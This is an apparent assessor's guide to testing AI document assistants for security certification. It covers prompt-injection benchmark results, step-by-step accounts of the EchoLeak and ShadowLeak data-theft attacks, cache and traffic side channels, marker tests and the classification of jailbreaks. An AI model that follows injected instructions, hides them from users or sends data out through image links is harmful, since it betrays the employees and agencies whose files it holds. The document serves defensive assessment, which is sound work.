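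A 95% success rate in this study doesn't mean that 95% of hostile letters would get through to the document assistant. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in tests against detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. Someone posting a letter to an agency gets no such feedback. But a serious attacker could sign up for the same commercial product, practise on it in private, and send the agency only the version that works.

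Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A low attack success rate is of little use to an assessor without a description of who was attacking, what they knew and how long they had.

### Results for recent models

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most of the other developers' models.

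Anthropic warns in its document that fixed benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and it also reports tests with more demanding attackers. The "probes" in the table are an extra safeguard that inspects material from tools before the model acts on it.

| Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with any success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with any success with safeguards |
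|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% (probes) | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% (probes) | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% (probes) | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% (probes and a check on actions) | 0 of 110 |

The first two rows concern the same model and the same 40 scenarios. The rate rose from about 9% to 57% because Gray Swan had trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on those scenarios, and it doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. The probes greatly reduced the share of successful attempts, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 scenarios. For an agency that could lose a confidential file in a single attack,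 the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds may matter more than the share of successful attempts.

The web browsing result is the best in the table, but zero successes in 110 scenarios are still compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.7%, if each scenario is treated as an independent trial. Anthropic also reused attacks it had developed against an older model, so the attacker wasn't adapting to Fable 5.1.

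Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to Fable 5.1, such as those that seem to involve hacking, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the successful attacks in the stronger coding test came from responses by the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. However, the filters had selected which requests it kept, so this doesn't prove that it would have resisted the rest. A customer who bought "Fable 5.1" would have been using both models, so an assessor needs to test whichever one answers.

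Other published results are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Fable 5.1, by contrast, was weaker in coding, so a provider can't assume a good result in one setting will hold in another.

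*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. At the second rate, about 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks of the kind OpenAI tested would succeed.

Published results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after the document on Fable 5.1. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, a provider that had tested the model with any other known benchmark could have truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

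A developer's results are a reasonable basis for choosing a model, but they can't replace a test of the complete assistant.

### Defences an assessor can verify

A capable attacker can get past most filters, so defences that still work after the model has followed an attacker's instruction are more dependable. Ordinary software can enforce these defences and an assessor can check them with conventional methods, but they all make the assistant less useful in some way.

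| Defence | How an assessor can check it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate privileges: the assistant can't open internal reports or send email while it reads text from outside | Load an outside letter, then request a report and an email | Employees can't combine letters and reports in one request |
| Human approval: a person confirms each sensitive action | Trigger an email and confirm that nothing leaves before approval | Interruptions, and approval becomes a habit |
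| Restricted tools: email goes only to listed addresses | Request a message to an unlisted address | Employees must write to everyone else themselves |
| Isolation: the model that reads outside text has no tools | Trace the letter's text through the code and logs | The assistant can't act on what a letter asks for; extra model calls add cost and delay |

Separating privileges follows David C's rule. A member of the public can't read internal reports, so the assistant shouldn't be able to read them while that person's letter is in its context. The assessor should also check that the restriction lasts for the rest of the conversation, because an attack in the letter could still work if the permissions return while the letter is in the context.

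Requiring human approval leaves the assistant more useful, but it depends on employees paying attention. The texts that worked in the study by Nasr and colleagues looked like routine office policy and could plausibly persuade a busy employee too. An assessor can test this by mixing a few hostile requests into many ordinary ones and counting how many of the hostile ones employees approve.

Restricting the tools is the simplest defence to test. If the email tool accepts only agency addresses, the reports can't reach the attacker by email, however persuasive the letter is. But the attacker could still get the assistant to send a misleading message to a colleague. The restriction also limits the damage when an assistant oversteps its instructions with no attacker involved.

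Isolation takes more work to build. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on preventing injection through a system's design. In one common arrangement, two models divide the work. For the cleaning complaints, it would run like this:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It produces a plan to find the complaints, summarise them and email the summary to the manager.
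2. Ordinary software fixes the plan and takes the manager's address from the agency's directory.
3. The reading model receives the letters and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. The software sends the summary to the manager. The planning model never sees the letters or the summary.

A hostile letter can still make the summary false, and the manager may act on that summary. But the letter can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient, because neither the planning model nor the software treats anything in the summary as an instruction. The assessor can verify this by reading the code and following a marked letter through the system, which gives much stronger evidence than a few hundred failed attacks.

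The arrangement works because the employee's request determines every step in advance, which some useful tasks don't allow. If the agency wants the assistant to read tenants' letters and book the repairs they request, the letters have to influence what it does. The provider could limit the model that reads the letters to a short list of repair types, take the tenant's address from the agency's records, and require an employee to approve any expensive job. An attacker might still get an unnecessary plumber sent to their own home, but the agency may well accept that risk.

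## Testing for data leaks through model outputs

An attacker whose letter takes control of the document assistant still needs a way to get the agency's files out. The email tool is one route, but there are others, some of which need no hostile instructions. For every route in the table, an assessor could cite a classic control that works as intended while data escapes.

| Route | Classic control | What the control assumes | How data escapes anyway |
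|---|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction puts data in a link, image or message | Outbound filtering | Data passes the filter, and approved destinations don't forward it | An approved service forwards it, or it leaves from a machine without the filter |
| Retrieval ignores file permissions | Access control and data loss prevention | Files keep their permissions and a recognisable form | The search index holds copies, and the model rewords them |
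| The model has memorized training data | Encryption at rest and deletion | The data exists only in files | The weights can reproduce it |
| Customers share a cache | Tenant isolation | Separate accounts have separate data | A fast response shows that someone else sent the same text |
| An observer studies encrypted traffic | Encryption in transit | Hiding the words hides the subject | The sizes and timing of packets form a pattern |

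### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files to answer questions. Its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which ran like this:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's detector for injection attempts misses them.
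2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter. Copilot retrieves the email together with confidential material and puts both in the same context.
3. The model follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. Microsoft's filter removes external links written in the usual format but overlooks a less common one.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It may load images only from approved domains, so the attacker has chosen the address of a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list.
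5. The Teams service fetches a second address contained in the first. That address belongs to the attacker, who receives the data.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral match the attack's steps to controls in SP 800-53, including input validation (SI-10), least privilege (AC-6), information flow (AC-4) and boundary protection (SC-7). An assessor could therefore have cited a control at almost every step. But Microsoft already had an injection detector, a link filter and a list of approved domains, and an assessor who only checked that they were running would have found nothing wrong. The approved list failed because a service on it would fetch any address it received.

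Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's later changes include removing images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high).

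EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click from the victim, so Reddy and Gujral are right only in a narrow sense to call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link that the victim had to click. The software developer Willison writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025) that he had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products.

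### Copilot's certifications at the time

On 25 March 2025, two months after Aim Labs reported the flaw and before Microsoft fixed it, Microsoft announced that Copilot had achieved ISO/IEC 42001 certification (Bell, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, 2025). The certificate covered Microsoft's management of AI risks. EchoLeak shows that a customer couldn't infer from it that Copilot would keep an outsider's email away from confidential files. This doesn't mean the auditor made a mistake, because receiving a report, fixing the flaw and publishing an advisory is roughly what a good management system should produce.

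An edition of Copilot for US government customers also became available in December 2024. Narloch (2024), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th*, described its data handling as compliant with FedRAMP but didn't give a level. Microsoft turned off web search by default in this edition to keep sensitive information inside the government boundary. That setting alone wouldn't have stopped an attack like EchoLeak, which leaked data through an image rather than a search.

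SOC 2 offered little evidence at that point. *Staying Ahead of Compliance* (georgerozo, 2025) describes a Microsoft compliance update for July 2025 that listed Copilot in Type 1 audits, which cover only the design of controls, and planned Type 2 coverage for 2026. Microsoft announced its STAR for AI Level 2 certification only in November 2025 (Vaiti, *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, 2025), and that certification builds on the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

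Much the same thing happened a year later. Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 audit in March 2026 found no non-conformities and suggested no improvements, according to Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit*. In June the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws that could let an attacker steal a user's emails and files after the user clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link (Varonis' *SearchLeak*, 2026). The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated it critical.

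### Where outbound filters have to run

In EchoLeak the employee's browser made the first request, whereas in ShadowLeak, another attack from 2025, the request came from the provider's systems. A researcher's email contained hidden instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which had access to the user's Gmail account and the web. The agent found sensitive messages and visited a web address containing them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

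An assessor therefore needs a list of everything in an answer that can cause a network request, along with the machine that would send it. For the document assistant, the list would include images, links, link previews, the email tool and any connectors. Some entries are easy to remove. Amazon closed a similar leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*, and an assessor could verify such a change in minutes. Willison names three conditions that together allow this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The document assistant meets all three, and separating its privileges would remove at least one while it reads outside text.

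### Files the employee may not read

The assistant can leak data without an attacker if it retrieves the wrong file. The document assistant's application copies passages from the agency's files into a search index. If the application searches the index with its own account, it can find everything, so before it sends passages to the model, it has to discard those the employee isn't allowed to read. Some applications might instead send all the passages and instruct the model to keep some secret. An assessor should treat that as a failed control, because nothing outside the model enforces it. Applying FedRAMP's criterion on data separation wouldn't reveal this fault.

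An assistant that correctly filters files by permission can still expose them if the permissions are wrong. Narloch describes Copilot as using the data that each employee can access. Suppose someone mistakenly shared a folder of disciplinary records with the whole agency six years ago, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look. An assistant can find those records in seconds when an employee asks about a colleague. Collab365 notes that Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover a customer's own content or permissions, so the agency has to clean these up itself.

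Assessors may also cite data loss prevention, software that looks for sensitive material in outgoing text. It is good at finding data with a fixed format, such as a Social Security number, but a model can turn a salary of $84,000 into "about seven thousand dollars a month", which matches no pattern. Sensitivity labels are a better basis for such checks. A Microsoft tool carries a file's label over to text that Copilot generates from it, so the check no longer depends on the wording, though someone must have labelled the file first.

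### Memorized training data

Encryption and deletion protect training data stored in files, but a trained model may still be able to reproduce passages from that data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises early research in which attackers who could only send queries extracted hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. Later work found that extraction is easier from larger models and for passages that appear more often in the training data.

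Researchers commonly give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Commercial services add safeguards against this, but they are incomplete. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained varying amounts of copyrighted book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used different settings for each model, so the results don't rank the models fairly. All four models are well behind current ones, and a published book probably appears in training data far more often than a complaint letter would.

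A poorly designed test can falsely indicate memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that capable models will repeat text from the prompt, whether or not they were trained on it. Testers can correct for this by running the same test on comparable text that was not in the model's training data.

The document assistant's provider could use this method if it fine-tuned a model on the agency's complaints. It would write 100 fake complaints, each with a random reference number, add 50 to the training data and hold back the rest. The tester would give the model the opening lines of each complaint and ask for the reference number. If the model produced ten of the 50 numbers it had trained on and none of the others, it would have memorized those ten.

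### Shared caches

Model companies save computing power by caching prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the service reuses its earlier work on that text and responds sooner. If different customers share the cache, one customer can guess another's prompt, send it, and learn from an unusually fast response that somebody else sent it recently.

An assessor could cite SC-4, the NIST control on information in shared system resources, but NIST's discussion of that control leaves out covert timing channels. Ordinary access tests wouldn't reveal a timing leak either, because the attacker can be a customer with a valid account who measures response times, as in *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence.

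Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed a test for prompt caches shared between accounts and ran it on 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their prompts consisted of 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could have sent the same one by chance. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token of the response. For comparison, they also timed entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and used a statistical test to check whether the two sets differed. They limited the chance of a false alarm to one in 100 million, and set a stricter limit when they ran several tests.

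The researchers tested first with a single account, then with two accounts in the same organisation, where the service had organisations, and finally with accounts in different ones. They found caching at eight providers and caches shared between unrelated customers at seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. At those two, the shared caching affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's model shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. The most expensive version of the test cost less than $10 per model, so an assessor could easily afford to repeat it.

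Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct unknown prompts. An attacker would have to guess one token at a time, and each guess enters the cache and spoils later measurements. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since got further in *KeyPooling* by using the cached-token counts that many services report, which are more precise than timing. On one commercial route they recovered eight consecutive words of a secret they had planted. But each word was one of only four known options, so recovering ordinary English would be much harder.

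Sun and colleagues' main finding matters more for the document assistant. They studied relays, which are services that pass requests from many customers to a model company through a shared account. The model company treats the account as one customer, so all of the relay's customers share one cache. In all five relay programs that the researchers ran, one customer could detect another's prompt through this cache. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, the leak appeared in all five trials with the relay's own account and in none of the five in which each customer supplied a separate account. Of 28 popular models there, 12 showed the leak on at least one route and one did not on the route tested. The other 15 gave no clear result or weren't tested.

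The document assistant's provider is in the same position if it sends every agency's prompts through one account. The model company could then truthfully certify that it isolates its customers, even though the provider's customers share a cache. To prevent this, the provider can use a separate account for each agency, or attach an agency identifier that the model company uses to divide the cache. Sun and colleagues estimate that letting all customers share the cached public instructions, and dividing the cache for everything after them, would add only 1.7% to 2.5% to costs.

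A provider that runs an open model itself has to solve the problem in its own software. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), three widely used programs (vLLM, SGLang and LMCache) look up cached text without recording which customer it came from.

### Encrypted traffic

Encryption in transit hides the words of an answer but not their length. Modern encryption adds a small constant to the size of each message:

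size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Many assistants stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or a hotel's Wi-Fi operator, can see the packets' sizes and the intervals between them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths in 2024 to reconstruct 27% of responses and identify the topic of 53%.

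In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings. The best classifier scores ranged from 71.2% for an Amazon model to a perfect 100% for a Mistral model.

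A second estimate covered the case where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 of the models, the observer could still find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. In a million conversations, about 100 would concern the topic, and the observer would find about 20 of them.

McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the estimate, which goes beyond what the data can support. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been test cases and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be one in 3,900. At that rate, the observer would flag about 256 innocent conversations along with the 20 real ones. Those flags would be a poor basis for an accusation, but a hostile government could still use them to decide whom to watch more closely.

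OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some providers declined to do so. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each part of the stream. On one model, this padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five or adding fake packets had similarly small effects on another model.

McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless thought that padding probably removed the practical risk from known techniques. *NetEcho* (2025), however, reports that existing defences failed in seven common deployment settings and that its attack recovered prompts and responses with an average success rate of 95%. An assessor should therefore record padding as a partial mitigation.

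*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer benchmark in which attacks correctly identified the model 97.7% of the time from ten candidates, and the kind of prompt 76.7% of the time from six. Guessing would be right 10% and 17% of the time. However, the researchers downloaded these models instead of using commercial services, used only 60 different prompts, and assumed the attacker knew all the possible answers.

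NIST's control on transmission has an optional addition, SC-8(4), for concealing communication patterns. None of NIST's standard baselines includes it, so an assessor will normally check only that the connection is encrypted. An agency with very sensitive inquiries could ask the provider to turn streaming off. Someone observing the encrypted traffic would then see only the total length and time of each answer, which reveal much less than a streamed answer does.

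### Promises about training and retention

Providers often promise not to train on customers' data and to keep each customer's data separate. Keeping these promises should stop a model from repeating one customer's documents to another, but the provider could still store prompts, let employees read them or send parts of them to another service.

Data handling varies across Microsoft's products. Microsoft said it had opted Microsoft 365 Copilot out of the human review that its Azure OpenAI service uses to monitor for abuse, and that Azure OpenAI stored none of the data. But Copilot keeps prompts and responses as the user's interaction history, according to TechTarget. If Copilot Chat searches the web, it sends the queries to Bing under different data-handling terms. In the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft may save transcripts, partly to monitor for abuse.

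The word "training" also needs a definition. Copilot for Security customers could let Microsoft capture their data and have people review it to build Microsoft's own security model. Microsoft didn't share that data with OpenAI or use it to train the underlying OpenAI model. A promise not to train the underlying model on customer data would therefore have been true even while Microsoft used the data to build another model.

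An assessor can verify much of this when the provider controls the systems. The assessor should read the contract to see which models and uses the promise covers, then trace where prompts go after the assistant answers. If the accounts that run training jobs have no permission to read the prompt log, that is much better evidence than a written policy. The assessor should also ask which employees can read the log and check the record of who has read it.

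Testing a later model for text from a customer's prompts is less useful, because models seldom memorize something they have seen once. If the model reproduces a unique string, the provider has almost certainly broken its promise, but failure to reproduce it is very weak evidence that the promise was kept. To assess the model company's own systems, the document assistant's provider will usually have to rely on the contract and an auditor's report, and should ask whether that auditor examined the training systems.

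After an attack like EchoLeak, an agency without a log of prompts and retrieved documents might never learn which files it had lost. Keeping logs for a short time and letting only a few people read them is often a better compromise than keeping none.

### A marker test for the document assistant

A marker is a long random string that appears nowhere else, so finding it in the wrong place proves that data has moved. The tester needs two accounts at the agency, one for Ana, who supervises the cleaning contract, and one for Ben, who works in another department. The tester plants a file that only Ana may read, containing a marker and an invented fact, such as a fine of $48,210 for a flooded lift. The fact is needed because the assistant might summarise the file without copying the marker. The tester should not type the marker when asking about the file from either account, since the assistant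 could repeat it.

| Step | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Ana asks about the file | No marker or fact in the answer, which means that the test itself isn't working |
| Ben asks the same question in many different ways | The marker, the fact or the file's title appears in an answer or a source list |
| The tester withdraws Ana's permission, and she asks again in a new conversation | The assistant still reveals the contents after the provider's stated delay |
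| With Ana's permission restored, she asks for a summary while a hostile letter tells the assistant to send out the file | The marker appears in any outgoing request or unapproved email, or in a link that would send it if clicked |
| Ana types a new marker into a prompt | The provider's staff find it in an undeclared system, or in the log after the retention period ends |

To test the hostile letter, the tester should record traffic from Ana's browser and from the provider's servers, including requests to approved domains. Searching only for the exact marker could miss a leak, because the model may encode the marker or split it between two addresses.

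The tester can check the cache by moving Ben's account to a second test agency and using Sun and colleagues' four-request method. Ana sends a long random text, Ben sends the same text, Ana sends it again, and Ben sends a different text. The service fails if it reports cached tokens for Ben's first request but not for his second. If it reports none for Ana's second request, the cache wasn't working and the test is inconclusive. The tester should send the requests through the provider's own connection to the model company, because a test with two separate accounts at the model company would miss the sharing that the provider introduces.

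Ordinary software decides which files Ben may search, so if he sees Ana's marker even once, the provider has a fault that it can find and fix. But whether the hostile letter works depends partly on how the model responds, so the tester should report an attack success rate for that step.

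## Testing for jailbreaks

Suppose an employee asks the document assistant for a program that can break into another company's payroll system, and keeps rewording the request after each refusal until the assistant complies. The employee is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection a stranger's text would turn the assistant against the employee. The victim is the other company, which has no connection to the service. The agency's own files remain confidential, intact and available throughout, so an assessor who found the successful wording would have to decide whether it counts as a security finding.

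### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

FedRAMP takes its definition of a vulnerability from US law, which covers any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat the controls protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "an information system or its information". The employee defeated a safeguard by getting past the model's refusal, but the provider can argue that the refusal existed to protect outsiders and so isn't one of those controls. The assessor could reply that the payroll system is also "an information system", though that reply wouldn't work for a jailbreak that produced instructions for making a poison.

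Even if the assessor won the argument, the finding would probably get a low rating, because FedRAMP rates a vulnerability by its likely effect on the agencies that use the service and doesn't count harm to anyone else.

FedRAMP's definition of an incident is broader and includes violations of acceptable use policies. If the agency's policy forbids using the assistant to write malware, the employee has caused an incident. But FedRAMP defines an incident as reportable only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The provider could detect the misuse, close the employee's account and still have nothing to report under that definition.

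Whether an assessment covers jailbreaks depends on the scheme. Australia's manual calls for detecting prompts designed to produce harmful content, so an IRAP assessor can record a missing safeguard as a gap. Under SOC 2, it depends on whether the provider wrote a control about refusals, and under ISO/IEC 42001, on whether the company listed misuse among its risks. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they run.

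### Security failure or content problem

Cloud security schemes have good reasons to leave jailbreak testing to other bodies. An assessor trained in cloud security can't judge whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, but a government institute can employ chemists. Developers also set different rules about what their models may write, so one assistant may refuse a question that another answers, and this doesn't mean that either is insecure. A cloud security programme that graded answers would also, in effect, decide what civil servants may ask about.

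The case for testing jailbreaks is strongest when the assistant can take actions as well as produce text. Suppose the provider's system instructions forbid the assistant from emailing more than five people at once. If an employee gets it to email the whole agency anyway, a restriction that the provider relied on has failed. An outsider could try the same wording in a letter that the assistant processes. The assessor should report the failure and recommend that the email tool enforce the limit.

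Exposed system instructions are harder to classify. Anthropic publishes its own and doesn't treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk, which is sensible as long as they contain nothing secret. But if an agency's instructions name the people it is investigating, they are customer data, and a user who extracts them without permission has breached confidentiality.

A jailbreak can also make a service unavailable to its customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that unlocked its hacking abilities. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities, so it disabled the model for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*). An agency that depended on Fable 5 would have lost access because of how someone else used the model.

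It is more useful to sort jailbreaks by what the user gains than to give one answer for all of them.

| What the user gains | Who is harmed | How an assessor could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Records the user has no permission to read | The agency and the people in the records | A security finding, since software outside the model should enforce permissions |
| A tool action that the provider meant to forbid | The agency, or whoever is on the receiving end | A security finding |
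| The system instructions | Usually nobody | A finding only if they hold secrets or customer data |
| Help with attacking another organisation's systems | That organisation | Arguable under FedRAMP's definition; report the evidence on the model's safeguards |
| Other dangerous or offensive text | The public | Mostly a matter for specialist bodies; check that the safeguards the provider advertises are running |

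The US think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than one that gets a single prohibited answer, because most serious attacks take many steps and the attacker needs help with each one.

Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score how much the jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the combined score but not lower it.

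Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but it would now rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares that rating to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. Assessors can use such scales to judge how bad the known jailbreaks are, which is more useful than checking whether any exist. The scales measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, so an agency still has to work out the harm to itself.

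### Evidence an assessor could accept

Few assessors have the time or expertise to test a model's refusals thoroughly, so they will rely partly on tests done by others. The choice of questions largely determines what those tests can show.

| Evidence | Who chooses the questions | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's red-team report | The provider or a firm it pays | How the complete assistant responds, with its own tools and filters | The provider can leave out topics |
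| System card | The model's developer | How well the model and the developer's safeguards resist misuse | The provider may use different settings |
| Government institute's test | The institute, with the developer's cooperation | How long experts need to break the safeguards | Concentrates on the most severe kinds of misuse |
| Bug bounty | The developer sets the goal and participants choose the attacks | Whether motivated outsiders succeeded | The results may be confidential |
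| Independent benchmark | Its publisher | How models compare under the same conditions | Covers the model and not the certified service |
| Assessor's own test | The assessor, within agreed limits | Whether the provider's claims hold for this service | Little time |

Before taking reassurance from a bug bounty that nobody has won, the assessor should ask how many people took part and how many reports the developer rejected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grade based on unpublished criteria. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and can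 publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

A provider's statement that it knows of no jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Assessors who run their own tests need permission from the model company as well as the provider, because trying to obtain harmful answers violates the model company's usage policies. Without written permission, the model company might close the provider's account during the test. Assessors can avoid some of these problems by choosing harmless goals, such as getting the assistant to break the provider's rule on mass emails.

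A goal like that also produces better evidence. FedRAMP doesn't accept a generative model's output as "deterministic telemetry", its term for a factual, reproducible record of a system's state. The email tool's log would qualify, but a second model's opinion that an answer was harmful would not. The tester should keep the exact prompts, settings and model version so that others can repeat the test. Even specialists find this difficult. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, still listed fully auditable and reproducible attacks as a priority for its jailbreak benchmark in February.

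### Recent results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests the Institute ran for the British government. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way.

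Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, so a good result on one topic may not apply to another. Davies also reported that models with openly available weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A provider therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

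The Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026 and found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks. Many of these jailbreaks took only hours to develop. The jailbroken model would find software flaws and write attacks over long, largely unsupervised tasks. The testers had access that an ordinary user would lack, which probably shortened the work. OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks and worked on mitigations, but the Institute expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

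In late July, the non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. This doesn't contradict the Institute's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, since the Institute had better access and OpenAI may have fixed the known jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test. But a provider that showed an assessor only FAR.AI's result would mislead the assessor.

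Anthropic brought Fable 5 back by 1 July with a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that led to the export controls. That figure covers only this one known technique. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones.

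Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has newer figures, which give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards of a model released in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

### Repeated attempts

A user whose jailbreak attempt fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

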